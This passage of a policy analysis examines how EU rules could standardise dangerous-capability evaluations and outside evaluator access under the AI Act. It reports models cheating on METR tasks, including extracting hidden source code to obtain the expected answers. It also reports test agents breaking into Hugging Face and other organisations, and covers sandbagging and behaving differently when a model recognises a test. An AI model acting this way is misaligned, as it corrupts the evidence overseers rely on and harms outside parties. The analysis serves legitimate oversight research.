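3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed 80 per cent of the time on a 2-hour task, 50 per cent on an 8-hour task and 20 per cent on a 32-hour task.

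METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
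| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose the model attempts a 20-hour task six times, with one honest success, two honest failures and three cheating runs. Its success rate is 17 per cent if cheating runs count as failures, 33 per cent if METR discards them, and 67 per cent if they count as successes. If the model cheats in all six runs, discarding them leaves no data for the task. This happened with several of METR's long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

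The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for time horizons. At that rate, a factor of 24 corresponds to about 18 months of progress. Depending on which estimate they used, an official could therefore take the same model for an ordinary new release or for one far ahead of its competitors.

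Counting cheating as failure seems the best default for software engineering tests, because a stolen answer does not show that the model could have done the work. This rule will understate the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. In cyber offence tests, however, breaking into the test environment may be the ability the evaluator wants to measure, and scoring it as a failure would hide that ability.

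To remove the 24-fold spread, a protocol would have to specify:

- what counts as cheating, with examples of borderline cases
- the exact instructions to the model, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat
- how evaluators look for cheating, and how many people review each suspicious run
- how a cheating run counts for each kind of risk
- whether evaluators repair a faulty task and run it again
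- how many valid runs the longest tasks need before anyone publishes a single estimate.

The choice of rule affects some models far more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11 per cent and Grok 78 per cent. Suppose two models each appear to solve 20 of 40 tasks, but one cheated on 2 of those and the other on 15. Both score 20 under a lenient rule that counts the cheated tasks, but they score 18 and 5 under a strict rule that excludes them.

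A shared rule would make results comparable without making them accurate. If every evaluator used METR's standard rule, they might all report about 11 hours, but the interval would still run from 5 to 40 hours. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

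### Reporting, statistics and documentation

Evaluators who keep all their runs can score them under several rules with little extra work. A standard could therefore require providers to report the result under each rule to the AI Office, along with the number of runs affected.

Estimates also depend on other choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed its statistics after correcting a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20 per cent, and reasonable alternatives to METR's curve would lower them by up to 35 per cent. Surprisingly, when METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50 per cent success at a shorter task length.

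Evaluators can use data to choose between curves. METR omitted one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the results on the omitted family. A curve with the same steepness for every model did best. A standard could adopt that curve, or at least require providers to name the curve they used, without waiting for agreement on which tasks matter for systemic risk.

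Standards would also need rules for measuring human completion times. METR's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that taking failed human attempts into account would raise time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Trends measured with one fixed method therefore seem more reliable than any absolute figure.

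Bisconti and Galisai suggest further requirements that do not depend on the choice of tasks. Laboratories would give a confidence interval for every safety-relevant score and declare which components make results vary between runs. Providers would list the functions they had not yet tested and decide in advance which changes to a model require a new evaluation. Drafters could build on recommendations from RAND and the International Network, which already cover much of the statistical work. These rules would make it easier to check whether providers meet the Code's broad demand for scientific rigour, but a provider could follow all of them and still test its model on trivial tasks.

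### Safe test environments

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported its own containment failures.

Article 55 requires providers to protect their models and infrastructure against attack, but it does not specify how to protect other people from a model under test. A standard could cover this without settling any difficult scientific question, because an engineer can check before the first run whether a test machine can reach the internet. The standard could require someone outside the test team to make that check. It could also require a list of systems the model may access, monitoring of network traffic, an automatic stop if the model goes beyond that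 list, and a procedure for warning any organisation whose systems it reaches.

Isolation makes evaluations less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Evaluators can partly compensate by putting copies of websites and online services inside the closed network.

### Tasks that soon become too easy

Tasks are harder to standardise because models quickly learn to solve them. Models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 per cent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. OpenAI used both benchmarks to evaluate its models' biological capabilities, and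 Anthropic used GPQA.

METR's larger set of tasks had an even shorter useful life. METR released it at the end of January 2026 and was already calling it "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR could not establish a firm upper limit on Claude Opus 4.6's ability because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above 16 hours.

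METR published a new version in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence on tasks related to AI research. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Open-ended tasks may stay difficult for longer, but people have to judge the answers, and two laboratories may judge them differently.

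Faulty tasks are a separate problem. METR sometimes has to repair tasks during an evaluation, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating exploited weaknesses in the test environment. A few faults do little harm while models fail most tasks, but they matter when scores approach 100 per cent. If a scoring error makes 3 of 100 tasks impossible, even a perfect model scores only 97 per cent and can never reach a danger threshold of 98 per cent. METR gives broken tasks as one reason it does not publish a 99 per cent time horizon.

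A handful of tasks can also decide the result. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15 per cent of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. The model had done especially well on a small group of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could exploit this by training models on the kinds of tasks that most affect the result.

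Even with flawless tasks, evaluators would have to agree on what the tasks should represent. METR concluded from expanding its own task set that it is important to define this. For example, a cyber evaluation could sample attacks on hospitals, phones or power stations, and a model might do well on one kind and badly on another.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) found similar problems across the Code's four specified risks. This external study for the Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's position. It is mainly about which models should count as having systemic risk, but its findings about tests are also relevant to Article 55. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature, but those for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations and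 notes that many such tests cover only narrow points or use questions written by models, which can be unreliable. The study's example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which later gave three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Vanschoren recommends clear procedures for running every benchmark, protection against gaming, and a group of experts to keep the tests up to date. The study suggests revising the tests every six months and letting evaluators replace them when better methods appear. It does not conclude that standards have to wait. But if a harmonised standard takes 27 months, which is an optimistic estimate, tasks that drafters fixed at the start would be due for their fourth revision before the standard took legal effect.

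### Elicitation and models that recognise a test

METR tries agent software (the "scaffold") and settings on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, so different models may get different scaffolds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its own agent software. A single compulsory scaffold would make tests more uniform, but it would favour models whose developers had trained them to use it.

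A standard could more easily specify how much effort evaluators must make than which techniques they must use. For example, it could require them to keep trying improvements until three in a row had each added less than one percentage point to the score on the practice tasks. That would stop a provider from giving up after one poor prompt, but the next improvement, left untried, might still have doubled the score.

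Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, either by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) or by behaving better than in ordinary use. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. It did not report how often this occurred, so the effect on the results is hard to estimate. METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, this may be because they have learned to evade detection.

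If evaluators can read a model's reasoning, a protocol could require them to count the runs in which the model mentions being tested. Suppose it does so in 60 of 200 runs, and breaks a rule in 2 of those 60 but in 20 of the other 140. Its overall rate of rule-breaking is 11 per cent, but the 14 per cent rate in runs where it doesn't mention being tested may be a better guide to ordinary use. The count of 60 is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning it.

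### Pass marks

A regulator setting a pass mark needs to know how much real danger a given score represents. Human uplift studies provide the most direct evidence, but they are slow and their results can be very uncertain.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 participants on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. On the main endpoint, 5.2 per cent succeeded with AI (about 4 of 77 people) and 6.6 per cent without it (about 5 of 76). From these counts, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the comparison group to 6 in favour of the AI group. An advantage of 6 points would almost double the success rate, so the trial does not rule out a substantial effect. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

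The result was also out of date when it appeared. The participants used models available in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the month of publication. Lee gives METR's estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. These figures are for software tasks and may be a poor guide to laboratory skill, but they show how much models can change while researchers finish a trial. A standard could specify how to run such a trial, but basing a lasting pass mark on one result would be unwise.

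Automated scores, by contrast, arrive quickly but may not match performance in real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom punish mistakes, as METR acknowledges. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks models can handle in practice.

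The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's agents did different tasks and the company estimated both the human times and the success rates. The gap may also be smaller for some dangerous tasks than for ordinary research. An attacker can check immediately whether attack code works, much like an automatic scoring program, while a biologist may wait weeks to learn whether an experiment succeeded.

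A pass mark for one kind of task could therefore be badly wrong for another. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer visually than for software tasks. A model with a 10-hour horizon for software tasks might have a horizon of only 6 to 15 minutes for visual computer tasks.

Even with better science, regulators would have to decide how much danger to accept. Two officials could agree that a model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1 to 2 per cent and still disagree about whether it should be released. A technical standard could specify how to calculate the safety margin around a threshold, but for now it seems better for the Commission to set the threshold itself.

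### Imperfect measurements in other fields

Supporters of early standards can reply that other fields set standards before their measurements were perfect. Scientists adopted an International Temperature Scale in 1927 and revised it in 1948, 1968 and 1990 as their instruments improved. Each version described its method precisely, so laboratories could find errors and convert older readings. An imperfect protocol for AI models could similarly reveal disagreements that remain hidden while every company uses its own method.

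Car emissions tests are a less reassuring precedent. For decades, European regulators relied on a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory. It made cars easy to compare, but manufacturers designed cars to do well in it, and the results became a worse guide to fuel use on the road. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The EU began to introduce a more realistic cycle and tests on public roads in 2017, after years of relying on a poor method.

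AI evaluators have less time to correct such mistakes than the scientists who revised the temperature scale, because the freezing point of water stayed the same, while new models can make a set of tasks useless within months. This is a reason to set standards for reporting, statistics and containment early, but to give any tasks attached to them an expiry date. For example, a set of tasks could lose its approval after six months unless evaluators showed that the best models still failed a reasonable share of the tasks.

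### Agreement between laboratories

Several laboratories could independently test the same model under the same written protocol. If five of them gave it the same 40 hacking tasks and recorded 13, 14, 14, 15 and 16 successes, the protocol would probably specify the choices that affect scores. With results as far apart as 8, 11, 14, 19 and 24, it would probably leave something important open, and the laboratories could compare their logs to find out what. They could also retest an older model with published weights each year. Because those weights do not change, a marked change in a laboratory's score would probably mean that the method had changed.

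The laboratories should then repeat the exercise, each using tasks it has written to a common specification. If their results still agreed, a harmonised standard could describe how to write tasks and let each laboratory keep its own set secret. If the results agreed only when the laboratories used identical tasks, it would be better to leave the tasks to a body that can replace them quickly, such as the AI Office or a network of evaluators.

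Five laboratories can agree and all be wrong, so they would also have to compare their scores with evidence from outside the tests. If human trials repeatedly found that models with higher biology scores gave novices more help, regulators would have some basis for a pass mark. The organisers could also include a model they had secretly trained to hide a dangerous ability. If most of the laboratories failed to find that ability, a low score under the protocol would be weak evidence of safety.

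## How independent outside evaluators must be and what access they need

An evaluator is much more likely to find a model's hidden abilities if it can train the model further or examine its internal signals instead of only reading its replies. It must also be willing to report what it finds, so the dispute over outside evaluators is about both access and independence.

### How access changes a result

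Limited access can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose outside evaluators test a model with its safeguards on. It solves 6 of 40 hacking tasks, fails 19 and refuses 15. The evaluators can't tell how many of those 15 it could have solved, so its true score could be anywhere from 6 to 21. They could largely find out by testing a helpful-only version of the model.

Evaluators who can't see the provider's training data records may also overestimate how dangerous a model is. Suppose another model solves 17 of 40 tasks, or 42.5 per cent, which is above a danger threshold of 40 per cent. The records show that the training data contained solutions to 5 of those 17 tasks. Without those 5, the model solved 12 of 35 tasks, or about 34 per cent, which is below the threshold.

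Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that better access reduces both kinds of error. Some of the gain is statistical. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, an evaluator who asks it ten times will usually get between one and five correct answers. With access to the probability the model assigns to each answer, the evaluator can see the 30 per cent directly.

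Greater access also lets outside evaluators use methods they otherwise could not. Training a model further on examples of a dangerous task can reveal abilities that prompts miss. A model's internal signals may show that it is underperforming on purpose, but the evidence for this method comes from models with published weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed commercial model.

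### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the Code's requirement for adequate access more concrete. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Replies and written reasoning, the helpful-only version, and filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data, and the probabilities behind each reply | All internal signals, and direct access to the filters |
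| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, and brief statements about the company's own tests | Detailed methods of those tests, and how the company configures the model's tools | Full test reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |
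| Matching term in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

They consider AL1 the minimum under the Code and think companies could already provide AL2. The AI Office could reasonably ask for more than AL1 for a full risk assessment, because the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and outside evaluators can hardly carry these out with access that is only best practice.

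One kind of access can't fully make up for a lack of another. Detailed test reports are of little use to an evaluator who has three days to read them, and a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). Time has been the most obvious shortage. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. But during a longer test, the provider may keep changing the model, and the evaluators may end up describing a version that nobody releases.

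Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the access levels are based on public information and one reading of the Code. The levels will also become outdated quickly, because "state of the art" depends on what access companies have already allowed.

### Deeper access without leaks

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving outside evaluators access. An evaluator with AL2 access could use the probabilities behind a model's replies to work out its size and parts of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use the helpful-only version to plan a real cyberattack. An evaluator who works for two competitors might unintentionally pass knowledge from one to the other.

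Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries use. The model can stay on the company's servers while evaluators send it instructions through a restricted interface. The company can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically and open only the files they need, and it can log everything they do. It can keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its own premises. Non-disclosure agreements can bar evaluators from sharing what they remember.

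Technical tools that let evaluators analyse data without seeing it are less mature. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that neither side can inspect alone, still require every party to be online at the same time. All these safeguards also take staff time at the company. A dedicated contact person would help, and standard terms would shorten negotiations.

These measures seem sufficient for AL2, and they weaken the argument that secrecy rules out giving evaluators more than question-and-answer access. They are less clearly sufficient for AL3, where a single leak could expose the model's weights.

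### The AI Office's scoring proposal

Access is useful only if the outside evaluators who receive it are competent and free to report what they find. The AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring them on qualification and independence. In its call for participants in the workshop on 15 July 2026, the European Commission sought organisations with experience of high-quality evaluations or a strong record of work on AI governance. It selected 20, and 19 took part.

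Under the proposal, an evaluator should know the field of the risk, have the skills to test models for systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. According to the European Commission, the proposal received positive feedback, but participants also raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office's replies in its report of 21 October are provisional.

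The way the Office combines the scores could matter as much as the criteria. Suppose it scored qualification and independence out of ten and required an average of six. A highly skilled team that depended on the provider for nearly all its income could pass with nine for qualification and three for independence. It would fail if the Office required at least five for each. Separate minimums seem better, because a biased report is unreliable even when a skilled team writes it.

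Strict minimum requirements for evaluators could also lead to less outside testing. Suppose only three organisations met the Office's standard for biological risks and all were busy. A provider could then use the Code's exemption for providers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one, and release its model without any outside test of those risks. The Office could avoid this by accepting a weaker evaluator under extra conditions, such as having a second team check the evaluator's logs.

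The Commission links outside evaluators to the duty to assess and mitigate risks in Article 55(1)(b), rather than to the evaluation clause in point (a). This could give them a larger role in interpreting test results, although under the Code they only carry out model evaluations.

The scoring proposal doesn't apply to experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92. The Commission's proposed independence criteria for these experts covered ties with the provider in the previous 12 months, such as shared ownership, staff or contracts. The Future of Life Institute (2026) called the criteria relevant but too narrow. A firm whose large contract with the provider ended 13 months earlier could meet them.

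### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators get access to a model shortly before release and finish within weeks. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for longer, with access similar to an employee's. They can follow a model through training, read internal records and talk to staff. This would help expose selective reporting, which ordinary outside tests barely address. For example, if a company gave its model ten attempts at each task, disliked the result and reported a test with three attempts, an embedded evaluator might find the first run in the logs or hear about it from an engineer.

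The idea of embedding evaluators gained support after the July attack on Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), in which the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, set five conditions.

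- Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, do no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may delay publication only for a limited time, to remove sensitive details.
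- The company doesn't punish unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

In its call for the January 2027 workshop, the European Commission cites this letter and *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, by the evaluator Apollo Research, as examples of what a proposal could cover. It also cites a white paper by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. METR published its own proposal in October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

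Several of these proposals come from organisations that do, or hope to do, embedded work. They know best what an evaluator needs, but they also benefit if the rules favour their way of working. The letter has support beyond these organisations, including from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

### What the companies have allowed

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. It began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow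 redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic has said it would consider giving it more access and publication rights after the review.

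OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four tasks:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR carries out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
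- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

Goodfire's work sounds closer to consultancy than to oversight, because its main reader is the company it examines.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

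Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the scheme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, at least for now, because an evaluator who speaks only to approved colleagues will probably hear the company's account of a disputed test before anyone else's.

An earlier dispute makes the restriction on conversations more worrying. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, and access to files cannot replace those conversations.

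### The questions for January 2027

The AI Office has invited written proposals for the January workshop and will use them to select participants and prepare a common document for discussion.

The Office asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that the company uses only internally. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, and who resolves a dispute if they want to widen an investigation. Other questions are how to credit confidential work when judging evaluators' qualifications, and whether a regulator should publicly grade embedded evaluators. The Office also asks when a provider may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should show that a redaction affects the conclusions. It may also discuss cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators.

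The answers could change what the Code requires in practice without any change to its text. Once several companies allow embedded evaluation, the AI Office could treat it as part of the state of the art. A provider that still gave outsiders only one week of access through a chat window would then have a much harder time defending its evaluation. This could also discourage a company from being the first to offer more access, if it expects the Office to make a voluntary experiment a permanent requirement.

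### When the provider pays

An evaluator that needs a company to renew its contract has a reason to be lenient. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. California began setting such rules in September, when it adopted one law on standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both bills, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they test.

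A ban on shares and success fees would catch only the simplest conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds many gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for outside evaluations. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The standard also allows evaluators' donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. And it can't remove evaluators' hope of future access, which may influence even those who take no money.

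Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. As a large firm, Accenture can survive losing one evaluation contract more easily than a small non-profit can, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Under the Forum's first condition, it would have to show that it does no other significant business with Anthropic.

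Financial auditing offers a partial model. EU rules for auditors of listed companies and banks treat earning more than 15 per cent of fees from one client for three years in a row as a warning sign. An evaluator with equal income from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below that limit. With perhaps 5 to 15 providers under Article 55, there could be enough clients for a few evaluators to do so, but not for a larger number of specialised ones.

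A common fund would be a better remedy. Providers would pay into it, and the AI Office or another public body would choose the evaluator for each model. If ten providers each paid €2 million a year, the fund would receive €20 million a year, more than twice the value of the Office's tender for evaluation tools. A compulsory fund would probably need new legislation, and evaluators would depend on the body that chose them. That seems less harmful than depending on providers, since the Office doesn't sell models.

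### Publication and trade secrets

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it did not want to approve full reports and only redacted confidential information.

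The companies' concern is legitimate, because a description of how a model learned a dangerous skill might also help a competitor train a better model. But evaluators sometimes need the same information to judge the risk, so no rule can separate all trade secrets from all safety information in advance.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the pressures outside evaluators face when they publish. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The two organisations stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting the report, they took into account the risk of discouraging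 other developers from inviting outsiders after an incident.

An evaluator can therefore soften a report without being asked. Editorial control alone doesn't prevent this. A right of access would help more, because an evaluator the company can't exclude has less reason to soften its findings.

The EU's AI Office already handles confidential documents, so evaluators could send it the full report and publish a redacted version. The Office could check whether the redacted passages were trade secrets. The public would have to trust the Office, but that is easier than trusting the company. The published version should state how much the company removed and whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

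### Too few evaluators

According to ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026), the Commission plans to fund an evaluation body in the EU to build up expertise there. The body would cover cybersecurity and start work in 2027. It would support the AI Office and help providers comply with the Act. These tasks need separate teams, or the body might judge a test it had helped design.

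Outside evaluation would not require an enormous number of people. Suppose ten providers each release two models a year, and each model needs a team of four for 20 business days on each of the Code's four specified risks. That comes to 6,400 working days a year, or about 32 full-time evaluators. Keeping a permanent team of six at each of the ten companies would take 60 people. If evaluators had to spend a year away after every two years embedded at a company, the total would rise to 90.

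Finding 90 people with the right skills is hard when AI companies can offer them higher salaries. Independence rules make the shortage worse because many of the best candidates have worked for a developer. The companies have also discussed preventing evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, which would protect secrets but stop a specialist from comparing the laboratories.

For the next few years, it makes sense to concentrate the most independent evaluators and the deepest access on the most dangerous models. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes outside assessment as indispensable because it brings independence and methods that internal tests often lack. Even so, a minor update may need only a check of the provider's own test logs.

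### Evidence that could settle the dispute

An experiment could help resolve the disagreement over access. Three equally qualified teams could test the same model for the same number of days, each at a different access level, then swap levels for a second model so that differences in skill did not distort the comparison. If the teams at AL1, AL2 and AL3 found that the model could solve 14, 15 and 15 of 40 tasks, deeper access would hardly be worth the security risk. Results of 14, 22 and 23 would be a strong argument for making AL2 the normal level and reserving AL3 for special cases.

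Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide useful evidence about evaluator independence. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most.

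The AI Office could try something similar by choosing a second evaluator to retest models that a provider's chosen evaluator had already tested. Both would need the same access, tasks and time. By chance alone, the provider's evaluator would report the lower danger score for at least nine of ten models only about once in a hundred times. An even split would suggest that payment by the provider does less harm than critics fear, and the Office could then focus more on finding enough skilled evaluators. It could also compare full and redacted reports to see how often a company's redactions changed the conclusion.

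## What enforcement since August 2026 has settled

The Commission can have a second evaluator test a provider's model without the provider's consent. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand access, appoint its own experts and fine a provider that refuses. By using these powers, the Commission could also define what the evaluation duty requires without a written standard. If it objected to one company allowing three attempts per hacking task, other companies would probably take that into account.

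As of 4 December 2026, it had made no such objection in public. It had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, but had announced no formal proceedings, corrective measures or fines.

### From a request to a fine

The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the Office and a provider discuss how to improve risk assessment, a "first tool of choice". The Office uses its formal powers when these dialogues are not enough.

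Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's test logs. It might do so if a provider reports that its model solved 11 of 40 hacking tasks with three attempts at each, and the Office suspects that ten attempts would have given a more alarming score. According to Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

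If the logs are inconclusive, Article 92 lets the Commission conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting the AI Board. It could run the same tasks with ten attempts and compare the scores. It can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, even without suspecting a breach.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the market. If the provider offers suitable safeguards during talks, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The 2024 wording also lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and authorised representatives, but it omits Article 55. The Commission can demand risk mitigation only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It therefore has no clear power to order a provider to repeat a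 poor test of a model that seems safe, though it could persuade the provider to do so or move towards a fine.

Under Article 101, a fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the maximum is always €15 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaching its duties under the Act, giving misleading information, refusing access or ignoring a corrective measure.

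Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert can prompt the Commission to act but does not oblige it to. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its provider.

### How the Commission may test a model

The Act is vague about access. It mentions programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission published a draft of more detailed rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the law firm CMS (2026). The Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings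 Implementing Act*.

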